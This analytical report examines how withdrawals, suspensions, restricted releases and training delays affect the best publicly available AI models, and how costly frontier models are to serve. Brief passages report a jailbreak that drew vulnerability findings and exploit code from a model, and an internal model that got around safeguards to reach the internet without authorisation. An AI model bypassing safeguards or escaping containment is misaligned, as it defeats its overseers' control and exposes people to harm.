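A, the capability of the best available model, falls only when a developer withdraws the leading model, and it falls by that model's margin over the runner-up. It recovers when the model returns or a rival sells one as good. These margins have often been small. On Epoch's index, Claude 3 Opus led GPT-4 by 0.3 points in early 2024, and Claude Fable 5 led by no more than 0.8 points in June 2026.

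### Models that used too much compute

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as a research preview, priced at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. In its launch notice to developers, OpenAI described the model as very large and compute-intensive. The company had not decided whether to keep serving the model, because it had to balance current services against building future models.

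By 14 April it had decided. That day it launched GPT-4.1 at $2 and $8 per million tokens, and in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* the company gave developers three months to stop using GPT-4.5. Its reason was that GPT-4.1 did as well or better on many important tasks, with much lower cost and shorter waits. GPT-4.5 left the API on 14 July 2025. OpenAI's own test results, some of which appear here, support that reason only in part:

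| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4.1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 36.7% | 48.1% | 74.3% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 69.5% | 66.3% | 75.7% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 38.0% | 54.6% | 41.0% |
| Freelance programming jobs (SWE-Lancer) | 37.3% | 35.1% | 32.1% |
| Following hard instructions (OpenAI's own test) | 54.0% | 49.1% | 51.3% |

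OpenAI published 14 results for both GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1 on academic, coding and instruction-following tests. GPT-4.5 was ahead on nine, GPT-4.1 on four, and they tied on one. But the reasoning model o1 beat GPT-4.5 on 11 of the 14, and by July OpenAI was also selling o1's successor, o3. Because GPT-4.5 was not the strongest model on sale, removing it probably did not lower the best available capability overall.

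The developers who complained mostly valued qualities these tests don't measure. VentureBeat (2025) reported that some used GPT-4.5 every day and praised its tone and reliability. One user in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14* offered to pay more to keep it. OpenAI had praised the model's creativity, humour and writing, and promised to carry them into later models. The best writing available through the API may have got worse that July, but the only evidence is users' opinions.

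GPT-4.5 remained in ChatGPT for individual users, though in August some reported that it had disappeared from there too when GPT-5 launched. It must have stayed or returned for others, because OpenAI said in its release notes that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 27 June 2026, citing limited use.

The video generator Sora was a bigger product, and OpenAI closed it for a similar reason. The Sora app launched in September 2025 and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. By January downloads had fallen 45%, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), which reported the closure on 24 March. OpenAI wanted to focus its staff and computing power on fewer products, and a spokesperson told Engadget that demand for compute was growing. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI cuts Sora with $1M-a-day costs to free up resources* (2026) put the cost of running Sora at about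 $1 million a day. A planned deal in which Disney would have licensed more than 200 characters and invested $1 billion in OpenAI also ended.

Sora's app and website closed on 26 April 2026. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the last day of the API. Axios reported that OpenAI also dropped its plan to add video generation to ChatGPT. The research team moved on to simulating the physical world for robotics. People who liked Sora lost the app and its community, but probably not the best video model on the market. Industry sources had told The Verge that Sora lagged behind its competitors (Field, 2026, *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*).

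In both cases OpenAI gave up a model that used a lot of compute and that other models could mostly replace. The next compute-intensive model may be harder to replace. Axios reported in March that every frontier company was short of processing power, so rivals could face the same choice at the same time.

### Models replaced by their successors

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after many users objected. OpenAI (2026) explained that some users had wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model. Others had become attached to GPT-4o, whose style The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) described as people-pleasing. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. With ChatGPT's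 hundreds of millions of users, that could still be several hundred thousand people.

GPT-5 was a much stronger model, scoring 150 on Epoch's index, over 20 points more than GPT-4o scored at its release in May 2024. The capability of the best available model therefore rose on the day GPT-4o disappeared, but the people who complained had a real grievance because they had lost the model they preferred.

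OpenAI now retires models from ChatGPT every few months. It retired GPT-5's main versions on the same day as GPT-4o, and its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives 11 March 2026 as the retirement date for GPT-5.1, which was then about four months old. Both GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 stayed in the API, which helps software developers but few ordinary users. Retiring models this often does little harm as long as each new model is better than the one it replaces.

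### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, the highest-scoring public model. Anthropic had released it on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, the version for vetted organisations. On 12 June the government placed both under export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology from the US. The order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to switch off both models for everyone to be sure of complying. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

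According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 in a way that got past its safeguards, and it identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. In Anthropic's later tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

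If Anthropic is right, attackers could get elsewhere almost everything the suspension kept from them. But this evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted its best product back on sale, and the government did not explain its concern in detail in its letter. Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists the conditions set out in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls, which may be why Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*,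 called the outcome a fragile truce.

The public had Fable 5 for three days, then lost access to it for 19. People could still use GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7 on Epoch's index against 162.5 for Fable 5. The top score among publicly available models therefore fell by at most 0.8 points. That is less than the margin of error on the scores and equal to about three weeks of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. Anthropic's customers could use its older models throughout, but a company that wanted the best remaining model had to switch to OpenAI.

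Fable 5 was also slightly less useful when it came back. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, to block the technique in the Amazon report. The classifier blocked it in over 99% of cases, but also diverted a larger number of harmless coding and debugging requests to Opus 4.8. Subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, after which they had to buy credits. The weights were the same as in June, so only the quality of the service fell.

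Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over access a "kill switch", according to Sobhan. The order targeted foreigners, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them from foreign users. If a company could verify nationality, it could keep selling to Americans alone. The best model available to a person would then depend on their nationality, and might differ between colleagues in the same office.

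### Models offered only to selected customers

Some of the strongest models never go on general sale. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. The company claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model, and that Fable 5, its public counterpart, gives attackers no help they couldn't get from other public models. The two share weights, so Anthropic has deliberately kept the best public model weaker at this work than the best existing one. The gap is probably small on most other tasks.

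OpenAI restricted a release for a different reason, a request from the government. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced three models that OpenAI was giving only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI had planned a wider release, and it objected that such a process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders". Earlier in June, President Trump had signed an order creating a voluntary framework under which developers offer new frontier models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners.

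For five days, two leading developers were both withholding their newest models from the public. This had very little effect on the best capability available. GPT-5.6 Sol has scored no higher than 162 on Epoch's index, so releasing it to the public in June would have raised the top score among publicly available models by at most 0.3 points.

The delay probably mattered more for price. OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle model of the three, as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the cost. Customers satisfied with GPT-5.5's performance had to keep paying the higher price until OpenAI opened the new models to everyone in July. Limits on release can delay gains in capability per dollar even when the withheld models are no stronger than those on sale.

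### Delays before release

A delay postpones the next rise in best available capability but cannot lower it, because the models already on sale stay on sale. Developers have delayed models for many reasons, which outsiders often learn little about. Anthropic had planned to release Claude Opus 3.5 in 2024. The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* reported that in November that year its chief executive, Dario Amodei, would say only that the model would come "at some point". Anthropic later sold Opus 4 instead, and outsiders could not tell how good Opus 3.5 was or whether the company had finished training it.

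Safety tests have also caused delays. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* reported that in July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model for the second time that summer because its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted more tests. Developers have a stronger reason to delay open-weight models because they cannot recall weights that other people have downloaded.

In September 2026 OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that an internal model had got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. On 30 November Anthropic announced its own delay in an essay by Amodei. It moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and said this was a precaution and that no incident had prompted it.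 "We will extend the delay if we are not satisfied", Amodei wrote, as quoted by Sambad English.

Anthropic was using the delay to protect its model weights from theft and to make its models behave more reliably. It moved more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work, on top of the dozens it had moved earlier. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

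*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers for detecting misuse, and limited the use of one frontier model inside the company while it ran more tests. Anthropic may therefore have had a stronger model than any on sale, but it published no score showing the size of the gap.

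Customers could still buy Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, and Anthropic's other current models. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra that autumn, and Rojas notes that both OpenAI and Google kept up frequent updates. At 14 points a year, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points on Epoch's index, which would be almost invisible on a chart, and Anthropic expected smaller research projects to recover part of the lost time. Amodei still considered the delay a significant setback, because the leading US companies are often only a few months apart.

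### Whether rivals fill the gap

So far, competition has made withdrawals fairly harmless. When Anthropic lost Fable 5, OpenAI had a model almost as good, and when OpenAI closed Sora, other companies were already selling video generators. A developer that leaves the market loses customers to its rivals, so each company has a strong reason to keep its best affordable model on sale and to replace it quickly if it has to be withdrawn.

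This protection depends on a close runner-up, and there hasn't always been one. If OpenAI had withdrawn every version of GPT-4 in the summer of 2023, its customers might have moved to Anthropic's Claude 2, which scored 119.5 on Epoch's index. That was nearly 7 points below the original GPT-4, which kept the top score until early 2024. The gap could have lasted more than half a year.

The lead may have been wide again in November 2026. Globaia's figure for Fable 5.2 is 174, and GPT-6 Astra had scored 166 in September. GPT-6.2 Astra's exact score is uncertain, but it was near the top of the index by then and presumably scored at least 166. A suspension of Fable 5.2 like the one in June could have lowered the best publicly available score by up to 8 points, ten times the drop in June.

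Rivals also can't fill a gap if the same cause stops all of them. This nearly happened in June, when the government had suspended one company's best model and asked another to limit its release. Anthropic warned that applying the standard used against Fable 5 to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It argued that every safeguard in use has some narrow weakness, so a regulator who treated one such weakness as grounds for a recall could recall any model. A compute shortage, or an agreement among developers to slow down, could also affect all of them at once.

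A joint halt in training would have a very different effect from a joint withdrawal, as a rough calculation for late November 2026 shows. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones, so the calculation uses the best American scores from six to 12 months earlier to estimate what Chinese developers could offer.

| Event | Best model left to the public | Change in best available score |
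|---|---|---|
| Anthropic alone withdraws Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra, probably 166 or more | Down by up to 8 |
| All US developers stop training but keep selling | Fable 5.2, 174 | None |
| All US developers withdraw all their models | Chinese models, roughly 155 to 162 | Down by about 12 to 19 |

The last row is an extreme case, since even the June order left older models on sale. It also assumes that people could still use the Chinese models. The fall might be smaller in some fields. Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s top models are back* reported that, just as Fable 5 returned, a Chinese model had matched a top American one on important cybersecurity tests. The middle row would not stay flat for long. If Chinese developers kept their pace, they would reach the halted American level in six to 12 months, though they might slow down without a leader to learn from.

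Anthropic and OpenAI proposed common limits on 30 November. Amodei called for laws that would require risk assessments and independent tests before a company trains or uses a new frontier model, and would let regulators block training, internal use or sale. Models above set levels of ability could go ahead only if safety and security had improved to match. Amodei argued that voluntary commitments were not enough because a single company that ignored them could put the public at risk. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence. The limits would change over time.

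Amodei also wanted to slow the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic would experiment with waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models, and he proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. The company could still use a new model for safety work once it had cleared it for internal use. Fable 5.1 came out 84 days after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 came out 69 days later. At that pace, a 14-day wait would take up about a fifth of the time between releases, and a 60- to 90-day wait could take up nearly all of it. Release dates are only a rough guide, because companies use their models internally before selling them.

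Rules like these would mainly slow the growth of capability. They would reduce the capability available to the public only if regulators also ordered companies to withdraw models already on sale, as the Commerce Department in effect did in June. A US law would not bind Chinese developers, so as long as people could still use Chinese models, the public's best model could fall no further than the level of the best Chinese one.

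## What it costs to serve a frontier model

OpenAI dropped GPT-4.5 largely because it used so much compute. Developers could drop other frontier models too if running them costs more than customers will pay, and critics of the industry argue that it already does. In October 2026 Anthropic published its accounts in its prospectus, the document a company must file before it first sells shares to the public. Outsiders can now check the critics' argument against one leading developer's figures.

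### The cost of a million tokens

A provider pays for servers by the hour and sells tokens by the million. If a server costs P dollars an hour, produces r tokens a second when it is busy, and is busy for a fraction u of the time, then a million tokens cost

C = 1,000,000 × P / (3,600 × r × u).

A hypothetical server with eight chips rents for $3 per chip per hour, or $24 in total, and produces 5,000 tokens a second. These numbers are invented but plausible. If the server is always busy, it produces 18 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost $1.33. If it is busy only 30% of the time, it produces 5.4 million tokens an hour, and a million tokens cost $4.44. A provider that charged $3 per million tokens would make money only if its servers were busy more than 44% of the time.

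Keeping servers busy is hard because people use these products mostly in working hours. A provider that wants to answer promptly at peak times has to pay for servers that sit idle at night. Large developers can use idle servers for research. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Sharing makes good use of the chips but makes it harder to say what serving customers costs.

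### Why some tokens cost more than others

A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to read the weights from memory. The speed at which they can do this, called memory bandwidth, usually limits how fast a model writes. Suppose the weights take up 500 gigabytes and the server's eight chips together read 25,000 gigabytes a second. They can read the weights 50 times a second, so a single user gets 50 tokens a second. If the server costs $24 an hour, a million tokens cost that user $133.

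Providers get around this by batching, which means answering many requests at once. The chips read the weights once and use them to write the next token of every request in the batch. With 100 requests, the server writes 5,000 tokens a second, each user still gets 50, and the cost drops by a factor of 100 to the $1.33 of the first example. The saving is that large only if 100 people want answers at the same moment, so a popular model is cheaper to run per token than an unpopular one of the same size.

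Batch size is limited, partly because each request needs its own memory. The server stores intermediate results for every token in the conversation, and the chips read these along with the weights each time they generate a token. If a conversation's results take up 1 gigabyte, then 100 conversations add 100 gigabytes to every pass. The server slows to about 4,200 tokens a second, and a million tokens cost $1.60. If the conversations are ten times as long, each needs 10 gigabytes. A server with 640 gigabytes of memory has room for only 14 of them beside the weights, and a million tokens cost about $12. Each token therefore costs much more to serve to a programmer who gives a model a large codebase than to someone asking for a recipe.

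Model size affects cost for the same reason. Doubling the weights to 1,000 gigabytes would halve the number of passes per second and double the cost, and the model would no longer fit on one server. Developers limit the problem by designing models that use only part of their weights for each token and by storing each weight with fewer digits. Using too few digits makes answers worse, so a product's quality can also decline this way without a change of name.

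Reading a prompt costs less per token than writing an answer, because the chips can process all the prompt's tokens together. OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1 reflected this, with output costing four times as much as input. But models now write far more than users see. A reasoning model might produce 10,000 tokens of working before a 400-token answer. At $1.33 per million tokens, the working would cost about 1.3 cents and the answer about 0.05 cents.

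### The argument that every request loses money

The critics' case has five steps.

1. Every request uses compute, so each extra customer costs money to serve, which is hardly true of ordinary software.
2. AI companies charge less than this cost, because otherwise they would lose customers to their rivals.
3. Few customers would pay the full cost.
4. Investors have been covering the difference and will eventually stop.
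5. The companies will then have to raise prices, limit use or move customers to smaller models.

If the first four points are right, the fifth follows, and capability per dollar, quality as served and volume of use could all fall even though the best models still existed. *The AI bubble is already here*, an article in the European political magazine *The Progressive Post*, makes the first three points. It repeats an estimate that Anthropic gives its customers 25 dollars for every dollar they spend, but doesn't say who made it.

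Ed Zitron, a newsletter writer and persistent critic of the industry, argues in *AI Is Slowing Down* (2026) that AI needs $3 trillion or more in revenue by the end of 2030 to sustain itself, because of the data centres and chip contracts that companies have already planned or signed. His estimate of the building costs is rough. He multiplies 190 gigawatts of planned data centres by $80 billion to $100 billion a gigawatt and gets $9.5 trillion to $15 trillion, when those inputs give $15 trillion to $19 trillion, and developers may never build some of what they have planned. But his argument doesn't depend on losses per request. A company could make a good profit on every request and still sell too few requests to pay for its data centres.

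The first step is right, though the cost of a request falls as more people use the model. The second step needs testing, because companies that covered their serving costs would have no subsidy to withdraw.

### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic's filing covers the first half of 2026 and the same months of 2025. Tom's Hardware worked out the estimates and percentages in this table:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
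|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Revenue left after serving | 12% | 85% |
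| Revenue left after serving, partner fees and marketing | 2% | 66% |

In early 2025 Anthropic spent 88 cents of every dollar of revenue on serving its models and most of the rest on partner fees and marketing, so the critics were nearly right. Over the next year its revenue grew 14-fold, while the cost of serving grew only 2.3-fold.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude to their own cloud customers, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that these marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Sales, marketing and partnership costs rose from $120 million to $3.2 billion in a year, mostly because of the fees. 66% is probably a fairer figure than 85% for judging whether a request covers its cost, since Anthropic can't collect the money from a marketplace sale without paying the fee.

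Part of the improvement came from demand growing faster than Anthropic had planned for. The company buys most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so its supply in early 2026 was mostly fixed before that demand arrived. As demand grew, revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". Its servers were close to fully busy, and it had little reason to offer discounts. An 85% margin earned in a shortage may not last, and Anthropic warns that margins could shrink as new hardware arrives before the revenue to support it.

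### Where the other costs go

The 85% leaves out a good deal of spending, because Anthropic counts only the compute that answers paying customers as a cost of revenue. It books training, research and its own employees' use of Claude under research and development. Press accounts of the filing don't make clear where it books the cost of free users. Tom's Hardware estimated that free access cost at most $119 million in early 2025. That is almost exactly Anthropic's whole sales and marketing bill for those months, so the estimate probably assumes that free use is booked there. If Anthropic does book it there, the 66% already allows for free users.

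Anthropic also doesn't disclose how it divides its shared compute among these headings. A company that wanted to look profitable could assign more of the bill to research. It is possible to get around this by counting more and more of the costs against the same $16.29 billion of revenue:

| Costs counted | Revenue left |
|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | 85% |
| Serving paying customers and free users | at least 81% |
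| Serving, partner fees and marketing | 66% |
| Serving and half of research and development | about 55.5% |
| All compute, whatever Anthropic used it for | 45% |
| All compute, partner fees and marketing | at least 25% |
| Everything, including salaries and offices | −4% |

The 45% row is the most useful for testing the critics' second step. Even if Anthropic had used every chip it paid for only to answer customers, revenue would have exceeded the compute bill by more than $7 billion. So Anthropic did not lose money on its average request in early 2026, however it divides the bill, even with partner fees included.

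A provider can cover its serving costs on average and still lose money on some customers, most likely heavy users of flat monthly subscriptions. *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026) puts the share of first-half revenue from customers who pay by usage at about 80%. If the rest came from subscriptions, they brought in about $3.3 billion. Even if subscribers accounted for the entire $2.38 billion cost of serving, that would be only 73 cents per dollar of subscription revenue. Subscriptions as a whole therefore covered their serving costs, assuming that Anthropic's serving figure is right.

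The claim about $25 for every dollar could still be true of the heaviest users if their tokens are valued at list prices. Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving for each dollar of revenue, so $25 worth of tokens would cost it about $3.65. It would lose money on such a customer, but much less than the claim implies.

Research spending is harder to leave out of the cost of serving a model. *Anthropic's S-1*, an article in the finance newsletter OnlyCFO, reports that models released in the six months to the end of September accounted for over 80% of third-quarter revenue. Ordinary software companies can sell a product for years after writing it, but Anthropic has to keep producing new models to keep its customers, so some of its research spending works like a running cost. OnlyCFO charged half of that spending against revenue to get the 55.5% margin in the table, and called that share arbitrary.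 By the same arithmetic, charging all of it would leave a margin of about 26%, and subtracting marketing and administration would then result in a small loss.

An investor judging whether Anthropic is a good business should count the cost of research. But the cost of serving matters more to whether today's models would have to be withdrawn if money became scarce. A developer that stopped all research could keep selling its existing models at a profit until rivals with newer ones took its customers. If its rivals had also stopped research, it might keep those customers much longer.

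### A more expensive third quarter

Anthropic updated its filing on 2 November with results for July to September. Revenue rose to $16.96 billion, from $11.56 billion in the second quarter, but an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's explanation that it had spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term contracts, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute it books years ahead. The company had also recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations.

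The donation charges are unrelated to serving, and without them Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The short-term compute raises P in the formula, and the effect is visible in Anthropic's costs. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that compute and infrastructure costs for the first nine months rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, from a year earlier, which puts the nine-month total at about $18.8 billion. Subtracting the first half leaves about $9.8 billion for the third quarter, more than in the previous six months combined.

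Revenue per dollar of compute therefore fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to about $1.72 in the third. If all compute is counted as a cost of serving customers, which is a severe test, the share of revenue left fell from 52% to 42%. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company's own adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and the donation charges, also fell, from 19% to 15%. She also found that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts had reduced revenue by about $600 million.

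This partly supports the critics, since costs rose faster than revenue and competition was pushing prices down. But the margin was still 42%, far from a loss on each request. A developer that has to buy extra compute at short notice has more customers than it expected, which is a different problem from subsidising them.

### OpenAI in 2025

OpenAI has not published accounts like Anthropic's. Its audited 2025 figures became public through Zitron's reporting, which the Financial Times verified, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, leaving an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Its net loss was $60.4 billion, but most of the difference came from accounting charges that rise with the company's value.

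OpenAI therefore spent $2.60 for each dollar it earned. Its spending includes training, research, salaries and marketing, and the reported figures don't show how much went on serving, so they don't prove the critics' case. Customers' payments covered serving only if it took less than 38% of all costs. That is possible, since serving took 44% of Anthropic's compute in early 2025 and a smaller share of its total costs. But most of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users pay nothing, and answering them also uses compute, so OpenAI's share could be above or below 38%.

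About 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue and nearly half of its total costs went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier and one of its investors, so OpenAI's costs depend heavily on the terms it gets from Microsoft.

OpenAI's 2025 loss is weak evidence about whether its requests covered their serving costs by late 2026, because a lab's finances can change quickly. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute in 2025 and earned $4.6 billion. Six months later, its revenue was nearly double its compute bill.

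### Cheaper tokens and bigger bills

Token prices tend to fall over time. Newer chips read memory faster, engineers find ways to run larger batches, and smaller models catch up with older, larger ones, as OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Terra did with GPT-5.5. Competition then forces providers to pass on some of the savings.

What a customer pays for a finished piece of work is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens, and the second number has been rising. Reasoning models write more before they answer. Agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, add to the total in a less obvious way. At each step the model has to take in everything that has happened so far. If every step adds k tokens to the record, then over n steps the model reads

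k + 2k + 3k + … + nk = k × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens, so the reading grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. On a set of office tasks mentioned earlier, GPT-6 Astra took 24 steps per task and GPT-5.6 Sol took 45. If each step added 2,000 tokens, Astra would read 600,000 tokens and Sol about 2.1 million, or 3.5 times as many for fewer than twice the steps. If the price of a token halved while the number of steps doubled from 24 to 48, the bill for reading would nearly double. Providers soften this by charging less for text that the server has already processed, but the total still climbs quickly on long tasks.

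Efficiency gains can also outweigh a rise in token count. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, cost about 40% less per task than Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 cost about 25% less than Fable 5 on typical workloads. It attributes both reductions to "a combination of a lower price and improved efficiency" and says that it preserved its margins. If so, the lower prices did not come from a larger subsidy.

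The Fable figure conflicts with Artificial Analysis's finding that Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task. Both could be correct, because Artificial Analysis runs a fixed set of demanding tests, while Anthropic was describing typical customers, whose work may use more of the tokens that Anthropic had made cheaper. An independent measurement deserves more trust than a seller's, but a company whose work is very unlike those tests should run its own comparison before assuming that its bill will rise or fall.

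Customers who need last year's standard of work can usually buy it for less each year from a smaller or more efficient model. Those who insist on the newest model at its highest effort setting may pay more per task each time, and get better work for it. Their growing bills aren't evidence that capability per dollar is falling, because, as defined at the start, it falls only if the price of the same standard of work rises.

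### How providers ration compute

Under a flat monthly fee, customers have no financial reason to limit their use, and the provider pays for every extra token. At the illustrative costs above, $20 a month covers 15 million tokens if the servers are always busy and 4.5 million if they are busy 30% of the time. A customer who runs coding agents all day could exceed both figures, though one who asks a few questions a day won't come near either.

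Companies usually control serving costs by limiting usage. On 9 April 2026, OpenAI tightened the limits on its existing subscriptions to contain expenses, according to The Progressive Post. Anthropic also capped subscribers' use of Fable 5 when the model returned in July. These customers paid the same fee for less access to the best model, so their capability per dollar fell even though the price per token had not changed.

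Another remedy is to charge for each token. Most of Anthropic's revenue already comes this way, and Rolfes, an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, expects the company to drop subscriptions. Per-token billing shifts the risk to the customer. It removes the provider's reason to restrict heavy users, since they pay for what they use, but it gives every customer a reason to use the model less.

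Providers can also raise prices, but they have good reason not to while rivals are cutting theirs. Anthropic lost $600 million to lower prices and discounts in the third quarter, which suggests that even a company short of compute found it hard to keep its prices up.

Of the ways to cut serving costs, users are least likely to notice a cheaper default setting. Claude Code's lower default effort in spring 2026 was one example, and ChatGPT's fallback to a mini model works in a similar way. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicts more of this as Anthropic, with public shareholders to satisfy, designs Claude Code for cost efficiency over growth in capability in the near term. If this forecast is right, quality as served would fall for anyone who preferred the expensive version.

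A profitable provider would also limit usage if its servers were full, so a new limit doesn't necessarily mean that the provider is losing money. When heavy subscribers use Anthropic's servers, the company has less server time to sell by the token or give to its researchers. Limits caused by a shortage should ease as new data centres open, whereas limits caused by losses would stay until costs fell or prices rose. Anthropic's accounts fit a shortage better than losses. The public figures for OpenAI don't show which explanation applies.

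### Signs that customers are spending less

The critics' third step, that few customers would pay the full cost, now looks wrong for Anthropic's customers as a group, because they already pay it. They may still decide that the work isn't worth the money. On 1 June 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman called companies' concern about AI costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* reported his remark alongside a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. A consultant also told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. The story is second-hand and the company is unnamed, but accidental overspending is a natural risk of metered billing.

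Some of these customers may move to cheaper models. Matt Rogers, who runs the technology company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching was "existential" and that some open-weight models were as good "without the price tag". Anthropic disclosed that 5% to 7% of its revenue for the year came from companies using its products in breach of its policies. OnlyCFO believes these are mostly rivals using Claude's answers to train competing models.

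If many customers switched to less capable models, the average ability of the AI in use could fall even though the best available models were as capable as before. But there is little evidence of cuts. Forrester reports that some organisations have pulled back because of cost, without saying how many. The Bain result measures disappointment, and a disappointed company may keep spending in the hope of better results.

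Anthropic's sales suggest the opposite. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to the end of September 2026, up from more than 950 a year earlier. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much on average. That average leaves out individual subscribers, and a few very large accounts could have raised it a lot. The top five customers made up about a fifth of revenue in the third quarter.

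Growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Price cuts explain a little of the slowdown, since growth would have been about 52% without the lost $600 million. Mowshowitz blames a run of Claude models that users liked less than OpenAI's, customers' objections to how Fable handles their data, and perhaps a summer lull. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is close to saturation. One quarter of data isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Opus 5.5 should speed growth up again by the end of the year if Mowshowitz is right, but not if demand is saturated.

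A real drop in demand would also raise the cost of serving the remaining customers. Businesses that pay by the token can cut their spending within weeks, while Anthropic has to pay for many of its servers whether or not anyone uses them. In the example at the start of this section, the cost of a million tokens would rise from $1.33 to $4.44 if the provider's servers went from fully busy to 30% busy. The provider could lower prices to win customers back and accept a smaller margin, or raise prices and risk losing more customers. Anthropic's margins in 2026 left it a lot of room to cut prices, but a provider with thinner margins might have to shut down servers or stop offering its most expensive models.

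## How a loss of funding would reach the models people use

Anthropic's customers pay several times what it costs to serve them, but the company still depends on investors and lenders to help pay for new models and for servers it has booked years ahead. OpenAI depends more on outside funding. If that money stopped, the effects would pass through several kinds of company before reaching anyone using a model.

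### Who pays whom

| Who pays | Whom they pay | How soon they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Application companies and labs | Within days or weeks |
| Application companies | Labs, for tokens | Within weeks, unless they agreed to a minimum |
| Labs | Cloud companies and neoclouds, for chip time | Often only after five to ten years |
| Cloud companies and neoclouds | Chip makers, builders and power suppliers | Before delivery at best |
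| Investors and lenders | All of these companies, in return for shares or interest | At the next share sale or loan |

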